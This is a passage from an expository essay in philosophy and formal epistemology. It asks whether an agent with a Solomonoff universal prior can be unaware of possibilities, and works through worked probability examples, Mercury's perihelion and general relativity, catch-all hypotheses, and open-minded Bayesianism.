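# Whether an agent with a universal prior can be unaware of anything

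## What a universal prior is, what unawareness is, and why one is said to exclude the other

A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner starts with before seeing any evidence. Most priors cover a short list of hypotheses chosen for the problem at hand, such as that a coin is fair, favors heads, or favors tails. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives positive probability to every hypothesis a computer program can express. Leonid Levin made the proposal rigorous around 1970, and theorists of induction call priors of this kind universal.

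Unawareness is the failure to conceive of a possibility. Economists, computer scientists and, more recently, philosophers have studied it separately from uncertainty, because the usual rules for handling uncertainty assume a complete list of possibilities. A universal prior seems to provide such a list. Some therefore conclude that an agent with a universal prior cannot be unaware of anything, even if it is uncertain about many things, because it has already given some probability to whatever it later thinks of. Whether this follows depends on what it takes for an agent to have a possibility in mind and on what a universal prior provides.

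### Uncertainty and unawareness

Suppose a beginner at chess thinks there is a one in three chance that her opponent will take her knight, so she guards it. She is uncertain about whether the knight will be taken. But nobody has told her about *en passant*, the rule that when a pawn advances two squares and lands beside an enemy pawn, the enemy pawn may capture it on the next move as if it had advanced only one. She moves a pawn two squares and believes it is safe. She hasn't assigned that capture any probability, not even a low one, because she has never considered it. She is unaware of the possibility, and if her opponent makes the capture, her awareness grows during the game. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, illustrates the same distinction with the discovery of a crucial board-game rule.

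Decision theorists usually picture a choice as a table, with the available acts as rows and the possible states of the world as columns. An uncertain agent does not know which column is true, while an unaware agent's table is missing columns, and perhaps rows too. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, illustrate this with a conservationist who wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and considers releasing a moth that may eat it. Her table has one column where the moth eats the pear and one where it does not. It has no column for the moth becoming a pest itself and eating native plants, and no row for a targeted chemical treatment. Thinking more carefully about the odds of the two columns she has would not add the missing ones.

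Steele and Stefánsson define an agent as aware of a possibility, in a given decision, if and only if she could factor it into that decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Unawareness in this sense covers both the nineteenth-century industrialist who had no concept of a global greenhouse effect and the person who knows that long hours damage health but fails to think of it when choosing a job.

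Bayes's rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, offers no obvious way out of unawareness. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the evidence, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This moves probability among the hypotheses already on the list, but a hypothesis that is not on the list has no probability to multiply. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defines awareness growth as coming to entertain a proposition of which one was previously unaware. Such growth therefore seems to change the list itself, and many philosophers think that Bayesian theory needs amending to allow for it. De Canson argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate it as it stands.

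A person can be partly aware of a possibility. *Real World Problems* (Paul and Quiggin 2018) distinguishes restricted awareness from coarse awareness. A chess beginner who has never heard of *en passant* has restricted awareness. A player who dimly remembers "some odd rule about pawns", but not what it permits, has coarse awareness, because she has one vague possibility in mind where a better player has several distinct ones.

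*Financial Market Equilibrium with Bounded Awareness* (Guerdjikova and Quiggin, 2020) defines restricted and coarse awareness. An agent with restricted awareness considers only some of the possible states. An agent with coarse awareness treats certain distinct states as a single state. For example, suppose an investor can buy a bond, which always pays 1, and a stock, which pays more than 1 in a boom, say 1.5, and nothing in a slump. If booms are likely enough, a fully aware investor with ordinary caution buys some of each. An investor with restricted awareness who considers only the boom gives it probability 1 and buys only the stock. An investor with coarse awareness does not distinguish boom from slump, so she cannot describe an asset whose payment depends on the difference, and she buys only bonds.

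Leaving out the slump makes the investor assign the wrong probability to the boom. If she instead merges boom and slump into one possibility, she can be right about the probability of every event she is able to describe and still be unable to frame the choice she faces. A remedy for missing possibilities may therefore not help with coarse ones.

### How to build a universal prior

The construction starts from sequences of bits (zeros and ones). An agent's observations are encoded in this form, whether they are temperatures, chess moves or telescope readings. The agent has seen some finite string so far and wants to predict what comes next. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that any problem of inductive inference can be recast as continuing a sequence.

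A hypothesis, in this setting, is a rule that assigns a probability to every finite string. Mathematicians call such a rule a measure, and it must meet two conditions. The empty string has probability 1, and the probability of any string equals the sum of the probabilities of its two one-bit extensions:

$$\mu(\varnothing)=1, \qquad \mu(x0)+\mu(x1)=\mu(x).$$

The hypothesis that the bits are tosses of a fair coin gives every string of length $t$ the probability $2^{-t}$. The hypothesis that every bit is 1 gives probability 1 to each string of ones and probability 0 to every other string. A hypothesis can therefore express either a law of chance or a deterministic law. A hypothesis is computable if some program, given any finite string, calculates the probability of that string. Programs are finite texts, so one can in principle number them all, and therefore number all the computable hypotheses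 as $\mu_1, \mu_2, \mu_3$ and so on.

Next, each hypothesis $\mu_i$ receives a weight $w(i)$, its prior probability. Every weight must be greater than zero, and the weights must sum to at most 1. Infinitely many hypotheses can meet both conditions, since the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 1, but the weights must shrink. Under any scheme, at most a million hypotheses can have a weight of one in a million or more, and the infinitely many others must have less.

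The universal prior is the weighted average of them all, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, writes as a mixture:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w(i)\,\mu_i(x).$$

To predict the next bit, the agent divides the mixture's probability for the extended string by its probability for the string already seen. For example, a toy mixture might contain three hypotheses: "every bit is 1", with weight 1/4; "the bits are tosses of a fair coin", with weight 1/2; and "the bits alternate, starting with 1", with weight 1/4. The agent observes 1, 1, 1. The hypotheses assign this string probabilities of 1, 1/8 and 0, so the mixture assigns it 1/4 + 1/16 + 0 = 5/16. The mixture assigns four ones in a row a probability of 9/32, so the probability that the next bit is 1 is 9/32 divided by 5/16, or 0.9. Bayes's rule gives the same answer. After three ones, the weight of "every bit is 1" has risen to 4/5, the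 weight of the fair coin has fallen to 1/5, and the weight of alternation has fallen to 0, so the probability of another 1 is 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.9.

Solomonoff proposed giving more weight to simpler hypotheses, with simplicity measured by the length of a hypothesis's shortest program. In Rathmanner and Hutter's version, a hypothesis whose shortest program is $K$ bits long has weight $2^{-K}$, so each additional bit halves the weight. A 20-bit hypothesis has a weight of about one in a million, and a 1,000-bit hypothesis about $10^{-301}$.

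One can think of $2^{-K}$ as the chance of writing the program by accident. If we toss a fair coin for each bit and feed the results into a universal machine (a computer able to run any program), the chance that the tosses spell out a particular program of $K$ bits is exactly $2^{-K}$. This also explains why the weights add up to at most 1. No program is the beginning of another, so a single run of tosses can spell out at most one of them, and the chances of mutually exclusive outcomes sum to at most 1. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* defines the weight of a hypothesis as the chance of tossing any code for it, so a hypothesis with many codes can get more weight than its shortest program alone would give it.

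Solomonoff and Levin's version mixes a slightly wider class, that of all semi-computable hypotheses. A program can approximate the probabilities these hypotheses assign from below, with estimates that only rise, but it may never reach them or show how close it is. The probabilities of a string's two extensions may also add up to less than the probability of the string itself, because some programs stop producing output after a finite string. The wider class includes every computable hypothesis. In both versions, the choice of universal machine affects which programs are short, and no program can calculate the mixture's predictions exactly.

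### What a positive weight guarantees

The mixture is a sum of terms none of which is negative, so it can never be smaller than any one of them. For every hypothesis $\mu_i$ and every string $x$,

$$\xi(x)\;\ge\; w(i)\,\mu_i(x).$$

This property is called dominance. If a hypothesis in the mixture has a weight of one in a thousand and gives an event a probability of one half, the mixture gives that event a probability of at least one in two thousand. Any event that has positive probability under one of the hypotheses therefore has positive probability under the mixture.

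Dominance leads in one step to a guarantee about prediction. Measure a predictor's loss on each bit as minus the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. A predictor that was certain and right loses nothing; one that gave the observed bit a probability of 1/2 loses 1 bit, and one that gave it 1/4 loses 2 bits. Losses add up as probabilities multiply, so a predictor's total loss on a string $x$ is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole string. The regret of the mixture relative to $\mu_i$ is the difference between their total losses, and dominance puts a ceiling on it:

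$$-\log_2 \xi(x)-\bigl(-\log_2 \mu_i(x)\bigr)=-\log_2\frac{\xi(x)}{\mu_i(x)}\;\le\;-\log_2 w(i).$$

In the toy mixture, "every bit is 1" had weight 1/4, so the mixture's regret relative to it can never exceed 2 bits. The regret is about 1.7 bits after three ones and approaches 2 as the ones continue.

If a hypothesis has weight $2^{-20}$, roughly one in a million, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most 20 bits, however long the data run. Over a million observations, the excess averages at most 0.00002 bits per observation. If the hypothesis predicts every bit with certainty and is always right, the mixture can give the bit that occurs a probability of 1/2 or less on at most 20 occasions, because each one adds at least one bit to its loss.

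The guarantee assumes nothing about the source of the data, so it holds on every sequence, whether or not the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis predicts badly, the mixture may too, but it will do at most 20 bits worse than the hypothesis. Sterkenburg adds that when the data do come from one of the computable hypotheses in the mixture, the mixture's predictions converge to those of the true hypothesis with probability 1.

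The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. Suppose that, ignoring all other hypotheses, a simple one with weight 1/2 and a more complex one with weight $2^{-20}$ predict the same first billion bits with certainty but disagree about the next. Those billion bits cannot distinguish the two, so the mixture still gives the simple one about half a million times as much weight. If the complex hypothesis then proves right, the mixture loses about 19 bits on that single prediction, which is within the bound of 20. But it assigned almost all its probability to the wrong outcome at the one point where the hypotheses differed, which may be when the agent had most at stake.

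These guarantees come from dominance, which needs only positive weights. Sterkenburg makes this point against the popular view that Solomonoff's theory vindicates Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. On Sterkenburg's account, the mixture is provably reliable because it dominates every member, and it is unclear what the preference for simplicity adds. In the case of awareness, universality ensures that a possibility has some weight, while the choice of weights determines how much, and so how many bits the agent may lose before taking the possibility seriously.

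### The containment claim

Rathmanner and Hutter come close to claiming that a universal prior excludes unawareness. They are discussing an old problem for Bayesians. Scientists often invent a hypothesis after seeing the data, to explain what no existing theory explains, and Bayes's rule does not tell them what prior probability it should have had. Rathmanner and Hutter answer that with the universal class the problem cannot arise in theory, because that class "already contains any reasonable hypothesis". A person or machine working with an approximation will have considered only part of the class, but a new hypothesis still gets the prior probability it would have had from the start, $2^{-K}$. One then updates on the old evidence as though the hypothesis had been there all along. A hypothesis that merely has the data written into it gains nothing by this, since its program must be about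 as long as the shortest description of the data, which makes its prior probability tiny.

Rathmanner and Hutter discuss new hypotheses and do not frame their point in terms of awareness. The containment claim requires a further step, which is easier to see with the premises set out.

1. A universal prior gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis.
2. Any possibility that an agent could later conceive of, and that bears on what it will observe, is a computable hypothesis or a collection of them.
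3. So a universal prior already gives positive weight to every such possibility.
4. An agent whose prior gives a possibility positive weight is not unaware of it, but at most uncertain about it.
5. So an agent with a universal prior is unaware of nothing that it could later conceive of and that bears on what it will observe.

Premise 1 is true by definition, though whether any agent could have such a prior is a separate question. Premise 2 is a substantive claim about the world and about thought. In its favor, Rathmanner and Hutter appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, the principle that a computer can carry out any procedure one can specify precisely, and they hold that every known physical system is computable. Sterkenburg is more guarded, because treating the computable hypotheses as all the hypotheses is itself an assumption about nature, which he finds hard to evaluate. The premise also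 stretches the word "possibility" somewhat. The half-remembered "odd rule about pawns" corresponds to the large collection of programs that contain some such rule, rather than to a single program, and its weight is the sum of theirs.

Premise 4 moves from a claim about mathematics to a claim about the agent's mind, and its plausibility depends largely on what awareness is. If being unaware of a possibility just means having no probability for it, the premise is trivially true. It is not trivial on Steele and Stefánsson's notion, where an agent is aware of a possibility only if she can factor it into her decision as things stand, without further reflection. A weight in an infinite sum does not obviously give her that ability.

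A defender of the claim has a good reply, at least for an ideal agent. The mixture's predictions are averages over all the hypotheses, so each hypothesis affects every prediction in proportion to its current weight, without anyone having to single it out. If the agent could calculate those averages and cared only about what it would observe, every hypothesis would automatically enter into every decision. The reply is weaker for an agent that can average over only some of the hypotheses, or that cares about things that the bits describe only indirectly.

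The dispute matters in practice for updateless agents. Most agents in decision theory revise their beliefs as evidence arrives and choose each act by the revised beliefs, but an updateless agent follows the policy that was best by its prior. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes such an agent meeting Omega, an imaginary being who tosses a coin and asks for money if it falls one way, but would have rewarded the agent for its willingness to pay if it had fallen the other. The agent pays even though it knows how the coin fell, because its prior put the odds at 50–50 and paying was the better policy by those odds. A possibility missing from the prior plays no part in the choice of policy, and later evidence for it changes nothing unless the agent is willing to revise the prior itself, as Macé and colleagues recommend. If the containment claim is true, the prior includes every possibility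 the agent could later conceive of, so the agent can settle on its policy at the outset without the risk of having left one out.

An agent can "have" a possibility in several senses, and the containment claim holds only if the agent has every possibility in each sense that awareness requires. For example, an agent with a universal prior might observe records of chess games but not yet have seen a capture *en passant*. We can distinguish what this agent has from what it lacks by asking four questions, which apply equally to harder cases.

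1. Is the possibility in the prior? For *en passant* it is, since a short program can generate games played by the full rules of chess.
2. How much weight does it have? If including the rule makes the program 100 bits longer, then chess with the rule starts with about $10^{-30}$ of the weight of chess without it.
3. Can the agent find the possibility and evaluate it? An agent with limited time must come upon the right program among a vast number of others and run it for long enough to compare its output with the games on record.
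4. Can the agent recognize the possibility and act on it? The program is a string of bits with no label attached. To keep its pawn at home for the right reason, the agent must be able to tell that this string, unlike its neighbors, describes a game in which the pawn is in danger.

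## General relativity before 1915: scientific theories nobody had conceived

Mercury orbits the Sun in an ellipse, and its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, shifts slightly with each orbit. Under Newton's law of gravity, the pull of the other planets accounts for most of this shift. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier announced that some of it remained unexplained. The unexplained part is about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Astronomers searched for an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit, which they named Vulcan, and a few considered small changes to Newton's law. None of them had conceived of general relativity, Einstein's theory that mass and energy curve space and time. In November 1915 Einstein used that theory to calculate an extra shift of 43 arcseconds a century.

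Astronomers in 1859 were unaware of general relativity, rather than uncertain about it. Yet the claim that a universal prior contains theories nobody has conceived looks strongest in cases like this. General relativity has exact equations, ordinary computers can calculate planetary positions from them, and astronomers were already recording the positions of Mercury.

Each hypothesis in the universal prior is a probability distribution over observations, and Einstein's equations alone do not give one. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, point out that a deterministic theory yields probabilities for data only when combined with measured masses and velocities and their margins of error. General relativity therefore corresponds to a large family of programs, one for each way of filling in those details, and its weight is the sum of their weights.

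### Why updating cannot introduce a theory

Suppose an astronomer in 1890 gives probability 0.6 to Vulcan and 0.4 to some change in Newton's law, which add up to 1. When general relativity is proposed, it has no probability for Bayes's rule to multiply, however well it fits the evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn call this the problem of new theories. They consider it more basic than the better-known problem of old evidence, because a theory must have a probability before one can ask whether evidence raises it.

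Suppose the astronomer does find some probability to give it. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that evidence she already has still seems unable to help. By Bayes's rule,

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

If $E$ is Mercury's advance, and she has known about it for years, then $P(E)$ is 1. So is $P(E\mid H)$, since she is sure of $E$ whatever else she supposes. The right-hand side reduces to $P(H)$, so the theory is no more probable than before. But physicists have always regarded Mercury as important evidence for Einstein. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, write that philosophers still rank the problem among the most pressing for Bayesian accounts of science, and that none of the many proposed solutions is definitive.

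One proposal is to ask what a scientist would have believed if she had not known about Mercury's anomaly, but this is hard to answer because physics without the anomaly might have differed in other ways too. Another proposal, which Wenmackers and Romeijn trace to Daniel Garber in 1983 and which Sprenger develops in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2014), is that the scientist learns that the new theory implies the old evidence. This fits Einstein well, since he had long known about the 43 arcseconds and calculated in November 1915 that his theory implied them. But Wenmackers and Romeijn object that the proposal assumes the scientist already assigns the theory a probability, which leaves open how the theory came to have one.

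### A weight from the start

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, argues that a universal prior removes both problems, and uses Mercury as the example. A theory $H$ has weight $2^{-K(H)}$ whether or not anyone has thought of it or observed Mercury. Nobody has to add general relativity in 1915, because the universal class already includes hypotheses that are "yet unknown or unnamed". Because the weight does not depend on the evidence, one can update on all the evidence, old and new.

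Suppose, for illustration, that astronomers measure the leftover advance as 43 arcseconds, with a standard error of 2 and normally distributed errors. Newton's theory with no extra planet predicts 0, which is 21.5 standard errors from the measurement, while general relativity predicts the measured value exactly. The measurement is therefore $e^{21.5^2/2}$, or about $2^{333}$, times more probable under general relativity. An ideal agent with a universal prior would prefer general relativity to unmodified Newton so long as Einstein's program was less than 333 bits longer than Newton's. It would have shifted probability toward general relativity in the nineteenth century, as the observations came in, without anyone having proposed the theory.

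Unmodified Newtonian gravity is an easy rival to general relativity, but people worry about old evidence because a theory can be built to fit it. *Problem of old evidence*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical Dr. Bad who devises a theory of gravity specifically to give the right orbit for Mercury. One way to deny Dr. Bad any credit is to count only predictions made in advance. The entry contrasts this with Hutter's approach, which considers the length of the theory. On this view, Einstein's equations are too short to contain a hidden fact about Mercury.

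The American astronomer Asaph Hall was a real, more respectable counterpart to Dr. Bad. In 1894 he suggested that gravity might weaken with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, a value chosen to produce Mercury's advance. Writing those digits into Newton's program might take 20 extra bits. Hall's law would then start 20 bits behind Newton's and gain 333 from the measurement, as many as general relativity gains. It would therefore come out ahead of general relativity if Einstein's program is more than 20 bits longer than Newton's. Nobody has worked out the difference, but curved spacetime probably takes more instructions than an inverse-square law. If Einstein's program is 200 bits longer than Newton's, then on the evidence of Mercury alone the universal prior favors Hall over Einstein by a factor of $2^{180}$.

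Hutter's argument does not rule this out. He reasons that a theory fitted to evidence must be at least as complex as the evidence, $K(H)\ge K(E)$, while a theory built from scratch has complexity $O(1)$, meaning some constant of reasonable size. The inequality also holds only up to such a constant, and he gives 100, or perhaps even $2^{30}$, as an example of a reasonable size. The penalty for writing the data into a theory is large when the data are a long, irregular table of numbers. But in Hutter's own example, Newton's theory accounts for all of Mercury's motion except, more or less, the number 43. Writing that number down takes far fewer than 100 bits, so the penalty is small enough to fall within the constant.

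The decisive evidence against Hall's law came from later work on the Moon's motion, which ruled out his exponent. General relativity also predicted the bending of starlight, which British expeditions measured during the eclipse of 1919. An agent with a universal prior would take account of all this, and the bound on its regret ensures that it would not favor Hall's law for long once the two theories' predictions differed. It would just give the 43 arcseconds less weight as evidence than most physicists do.

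Rathmanner and Hutter repeat the solution with an example from older astronomy. In their account, the Greeks added epicycles (circles on circles) to an Earth-centered model until it fitted the data, and Copernicus replaced it with a more elegant model. This simplifies the history, since Copernicus kept circular motions and used epicycles himself, and Kepler later introduced ellipses. To show that the Copernican program was shorter in 1543, one would have to write out both programs rather than infer the answer from who turned out to be right.

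Hutter offers a way to bring description lengths closer to a scientist's sense of simplicity. One can measure a theory $H$ by the length of its shortest description given some background knowledge $y$, and so give it weight $2^{-K(H\mid y)}$. General relativity had a fairly short description for a physicist in 1915 who knew special relativity and Riemann's geometry of curved spaces, but a long one for Le Verrier. This makes preferring Einstein's theory to Hall's more plausible, but the weight then depends on what a person at that date already knew as well as on the theory.

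For actual scientists, the solution amounts to giving a new theory the weight it would have had from the start, then updating as usual. This is quite a good answer to the question of what prior a new theory should have, although a theory's length is difficult to measure. But it doesn't help anyone come up with the theory, so Le Verrier could have accepted it and still looked for the planet Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit.

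### The probability of the evidence if every known theory is wrong

A scientist who suspects that her list of hypotheses is incomplete can add a catch-all hypothesis, which is true if none of the others is. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed this in 1970. Bayesians need such a hypothesis more often than they notice. *The "catch-all" factor* (2015), a post about the statistician G. A. Barnard, gives the example of asking for the melting point of californium. The possible temperatures seem to cover every alternative, but californium might turn straight into a gas, or soften gradually as glass does. Applying Bayes's rule to the temperatures alone would still produce a probability distribution over melting points, on the assumption that californium has one.

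The trouble comes when the scientist tries to update. Suppose our astronomer now gives 0.5 to Vulcan, 0.3 to a change in Newton's law and 0.2 to the catch-all. Her colleagues search for Vulcan and do not find it. She thinks this result had a probability of 0.1 if Vulcan exists and 1 if the law needs changing. What was its probability if neither is true? Call it $x$. The new probability that the law needs changing is

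$$\frac{0.3\times 1}{0.5\times 0.1+0.3\times 1+0.2\,x},$$

which is 0.86 if $x$ is 0, and 0.55 if $x$ is 1. In the first case she should be fairly confident, and in the second only slightly more confident than not. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, argued that nobody can assess a number like $x$. The catch-all covers every theory that scientists have yet to think of, so to know how probable it makes the evidence one would have to foresee the future of science.

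Salmon avoided this problem by comparing theories only with each other. After the failed search, a change in the law is six times as probable as Vulcan (0.3 to 0.05), whatever $x$ is, because $x$ affects both probabilities equally. This approach is sensible, but two theories can both be almost certainly false even when one is six times as probable as the other, and in this example both were false.

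A universal mixture would supply the missing number. Take the total probability the mixture gives to the evidence, subtract what the listed theories contribute, and divide by the weight that is left. If $L$ is the set of listed theories and the weights sum to 1, then

$$P(E\mid \text{catch-all})=\frac{\xi(E)-\sum_{i\in L}w(i)\,\mu_i(E)}{1-\sum_{i\in L}w(i)}.$$

In the earlier toy mixture, suppose the agent has thought only of the fair coin, which has weight 1/2, and it sees three ones. The whole mixture gives this evidence a probability of 5/16, of which the coin contributes 1/16. The remaining 4/16 comes from the catch-all, which also has weight 1/2, so the catch-all gives the evidence a probability of 1/2, four times what the fair coin gives it.

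Salmon had in mind the theories that scientists will someday propose, but the formula averages over all computable theories, including the many that no human would ever propose, with weights that depend on the choice of universal machine. It also requires $\xi(E)$, which no program can compute exactly. Suppose an astronomer in 1880 could look these numbers up anyway. If the theories on her list contributed only a thousandth of $\xi(E)$, then 99.9 percent of the probability would lie with theories outside it, and she would have good reason to stop debating where Vulcan was. She could also ask for the probability of each possible result of photographing stars near the Sun during an eclipse. If the programs for general relativity had gained most of the weight by then, the most probable result would be that the stars appear slightly out of place.

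She would not learn why, because the number for the catch-all is an average over infinitely many programs, and she could not tell from it which few amount to curved spacetime. She could predict the eclipse result but could not explain or teach it, and she could work out what else to build instruments for only by asking about each possible observation in turn. By the definition that Steele and Stefánsson use, she would still be unaware of the theory, even though it would influence her decisions through its share of every probability she looked up.

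### Stanford and the theories scientists miss

One way to estimate how much probability the catch-all should have is to look at the history of science. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because it beat every rival they could think of, while failing to think of a rival that the evidence of the time supported equally well and that later scientists adopted. Reasoning by elimination is only as reliable as the list of theories it starts from. Stanford concluded that because scientists' lists have so often lacked the theory later adopted, we should expect our own lists to lack it too, at least for theories about matters remote from direct observation.

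Stanford's main examples come from the study of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body throws off tiny particles he called gemmules, which collect in the reproductive organs and grow into the corresponding parts of the offspring. This hypothesis, pangenesis, could account for children who resemble their grandparents, and for the inheritance of changes acquired during life, which Darwin believed in. His cousin Francis Galton tested it by transfusing blood between rabbits of different breeds. If the blood carried gemmules, the offspring should have shown signs of the other breed. Galton reported in 1871 that they did not. Darwin answered that he had never said the gemmules traveled in the blood.

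Galton then suggested that a parent's body might not produce the hereditary material at all. Parent and child might resemble each other, like two prints from one negative, because both grow from the same stock of material, which passes down the generations largely unaffected by the bodies it gives rise to. On Stanford's reading, this possibility had not occurred to Darwin, although it fitted the facts he was trying to explain, and he had difficulty following it when Galton described it. August Weismann, who made the separation of hereditary material from the rest of the body central to biology, held that cells become different from one another because each receives a different part of the hereditary material as the embryo develops. He did not consider that nearly every cell might keep the whole set and use only some of it.

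Philosophers who think we should believe our best theories have made two main replies. The first reply is that later biologists kept much of what their predecessors said, such as that inheritance depends on material units passed from parent to offspring, so we can believe the parts of a theory that do the explaining and suspend judgment about the rest. Stanford answers that scientists at the time could not tell which parts those were. Darwin would probably have included the gemmules. The second reply is that a few Victorian naturalists are a poor guide to modern science, which has far more people, better instruments and more systematic ways of searching for alternatives. This seems right for some fields. But Stanford has argued that modern peer review and competition for grants also make scientists more cautious about radical ideas, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

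For an ideal agent, a universal prior answers Stanford's argument. He assumes that scientists have failed to consider a serious rival theory, but a universal prior includes every theory that makes computable predictions. The agent may be slow to favor the right theory if that theory's prior weight, w, is low, but overcoming the low weight takes at most log₂(1/w) bits of evidence.

For anyone else, the prior mostly restates the problem. "The truth may be a theory we have not conceived" becomes "the truth may be a program we have not run". But the worry now has a definite size, which is the share of probability that lies outside our list of theories. We can put a lower bound on this share by finding a rival with a short program that fits the data, but we have no way to show that the share is small. Hutter notes that one can approach the length of a shortest program only from above, because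 a search may turn up a shorter program but no general method can certify that none remain. A theory can therefore stand unrivaled for two centuries, as Newton's nearly did, without our being able to calculate how likely it is to have a better rival. Stanford's cases are rough evidence about that probability, so they remain useful even with the prior.

### Adding theories as they arrive

Wenmackers and Romeijn instead start with an agent that has a short list of theories and a catch-all hypothesis covering the rest. They supplement Bayes's rule with a second rule for when somebody thinks of a new theory, and call the result open-minded Bayesianism.

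Their example is a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for *Salmonella*. She has two hypotheses. Either the kitchen is careful and each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection, or it is careless and the chance is 20 percent. All five tests come back positive. The probability of this result is $0.01^5$, or $10^{-10}$, if the kitchen is careful, and $0.2^5$, or 0.00032, if it is careless. If she began with equal probabilities, she now considers the careless kitchen more than three million times as probable as the careful one. But even a careless kitchen would produce five infected dishes only about once in 3,000 visits. It occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive.

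Suppose the catch-all has a prior of 0.4 and each of the two kitchen hypotheses has 0.3. When the inspector thinks of contaminated strips, she moves 0.3 from the catch-all to the new hypothesis and leaves 0.1 for whatever else she has missed. The philosopher John Earman called this shaving off. The old hypotheses keep their probabilities, so the ratio between them stays the same, a constraint economists call reverse Bayesianism. She then applies Bayes's rule to the five tests as though the new hypothesis had been there all along. Prior times likelihood is 0.3 × 1 for contaminated strips and 0.3 × 0.00032 for a careless kitchen, so contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable. The tests that had seemed to establish the careless kitchen now confirm the new hypothesis, and the careless kitchen loses almost all its support. If she had shaved off only 0.0003, because contaminated strips are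 rare, they would still be more probable by about 3 to 1.

In their own version of the catch-all, Wenmackers and Romeijn use symbols instead of numbers for its prior and for the probability it gives to the evidence, because they agree with Shimony that there is no basis for choosing numbers. These unknown quantities cancel when the inspector compares two listed hypotheses, so she needs them only when she revises the list. Wenmackers and Romeijn openly accept that all her definite probabilities are therefore conditional on the truth being on her list, an assumption she is not committed to. De Canson also defends a catch-all, but within orthodox Bayesianism.

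Earman worried that if each new theory takes its probability from a shrinking catch-all, theories that arrive late will start with hardly any. Wenmackers and Romeijn can address this because they give the catch-all no definite probability, so it cannot be used up. A universal prior addresses the worry differently, and perhaps better, by giving general relativity a weight that depends on its length, regardless of how many theories of gravity people think of first. The two approaches complement each other here, since Wenmackers and Romeijn leave the prior of a new hypothesis to considerations outside their theory, and Hutter has a formula for it.

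### Whether such an agent reaches the truth

A standard Bayesian whose hypotheses include the true one has the same guarantee as the universal mixture, that its forecasts will converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. In *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) asked whether an agent that keeps adding hypotheses also has this guarantee once someone has proposed the true one.

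The guarantee holds if the number of later additions is bounded. After the last addition, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian with the truth on its list, and the standard theorem applies. But scientists may not know when they have proposed the true theory, so they may go on proposing false ones forever. Sterkenburg and de Heide proved that the guarantee can then fail, and that limiting the catch-all to a fixed amount of prior probability does not restore it.

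Their counterexample relies on hypotheses made to fit past data. Suppose the data are tosses of a fair coin and the agent already has the fair-coin hypothesis, with prior 1/2. That hypothesis gives the record of the first 30 tosses a probability of $2^{-30}$. Someone now proposes a hypothesis on which exactly those 30 results were certain and the next toss has an 80 percent chance of heads. Even if the agent gives it a prior of only $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, it ends up $2^{11}$, or 2,048, times as probable as the fair-coin hypothesis, and the agent forecasts heads at close to 80 percent. Further tosses will count against the new hypothesis, but by then the record is longer and someone can propose another like it. The agent can give each new hypothesis a smaller prior, so that it never runs out of probability to assign, and its forecasts will still repeatedly go wrong. Sterkenburg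 and de Heide observe that the danger here is that new theories get too much probability, whereas Earman feared that they would get too little.

With Hutter's weights, a hypothesis usually gains no advantage from having the results of thirty fair coin tosses written into it. Those results usually have no description much shorter than 30 bits, so the hypothesis starts with a weight of about $2^{-30}$ or less, which cancels what it gains by fitting them. The penalty on fitted theories works in this case because the evidence is long and patternless. An agent that picks its priors by a looser standard does not have this protection.

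Sterkenburg and de Heide stipulate that a new hypothesis counts as having predicted the past exactly as well as the agent itself did. Old evidence then doesn't change the hypothesis's probability, so it starts with the prior probability the agent gives it. They proved that, with this rule and a fixed stock of prior probability, the agent's forecasts of the next observation converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1, whenever someone proposes the true hypothesis. They conjecture that the same holds for forecasts about the more distant future.

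Under this rule, general relativity would have joined the list in November 1915 with no credit for explaining Mercury's 43 arcseconds, and only later observations, such as those of the 1919 eclipse, could have raised its probability. The rule protects against Hall and every other Dr. Bad, but it also discards evidence that persuaded Einstein. Hutter's rule keeps that evidence but relies on program lengths that nobody can fully determine. Sterkenburg and de Heide's theorem also takes effect only when someone proposes the true hypothesis, and it sets no limit on how long that may take. For Mercury, it took 56 years from Le Verrier's announcement.

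## A wrapped book: having a possibility in the prior without recognizing it

General relativity was missing from every astronomer's list in 1859 because nobody had thought of it. More often, people are unaware of something that others already know. De Canson gives the example of someone who has never heard of short stories and wonders whether a wrapped book she has received is a novel or a collection of poems. Later she learns that short stories exist and realizes the book might be a collection of them. The example shows how a person can give a possibility some probability without being able to recognize it.

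### The propositions before and after

Philosophers represent what an agent can believe by a set of propositions called a Boolean algebra. If the set contains two propositions, it also contains their negations, their conjunction ("both") and their disjunction ("either"). So if the receiver can entertain "novel" and "poems", she can also entertain "neither a novel nor poems" ("other" for short).

Novel, poems and other are the three basic cells of her algebra, and they generate eight propositions, because each proposition either includes or leaves out each cell. When she learns about short stories, "other" splits into "stories" and "other still". Four cells generate sixteen propositions. All eight of the old ones are among them, since "other" survives as "stories or other still". With some illustrative probabilities, the change looks like this:

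| Before | Probability | After | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
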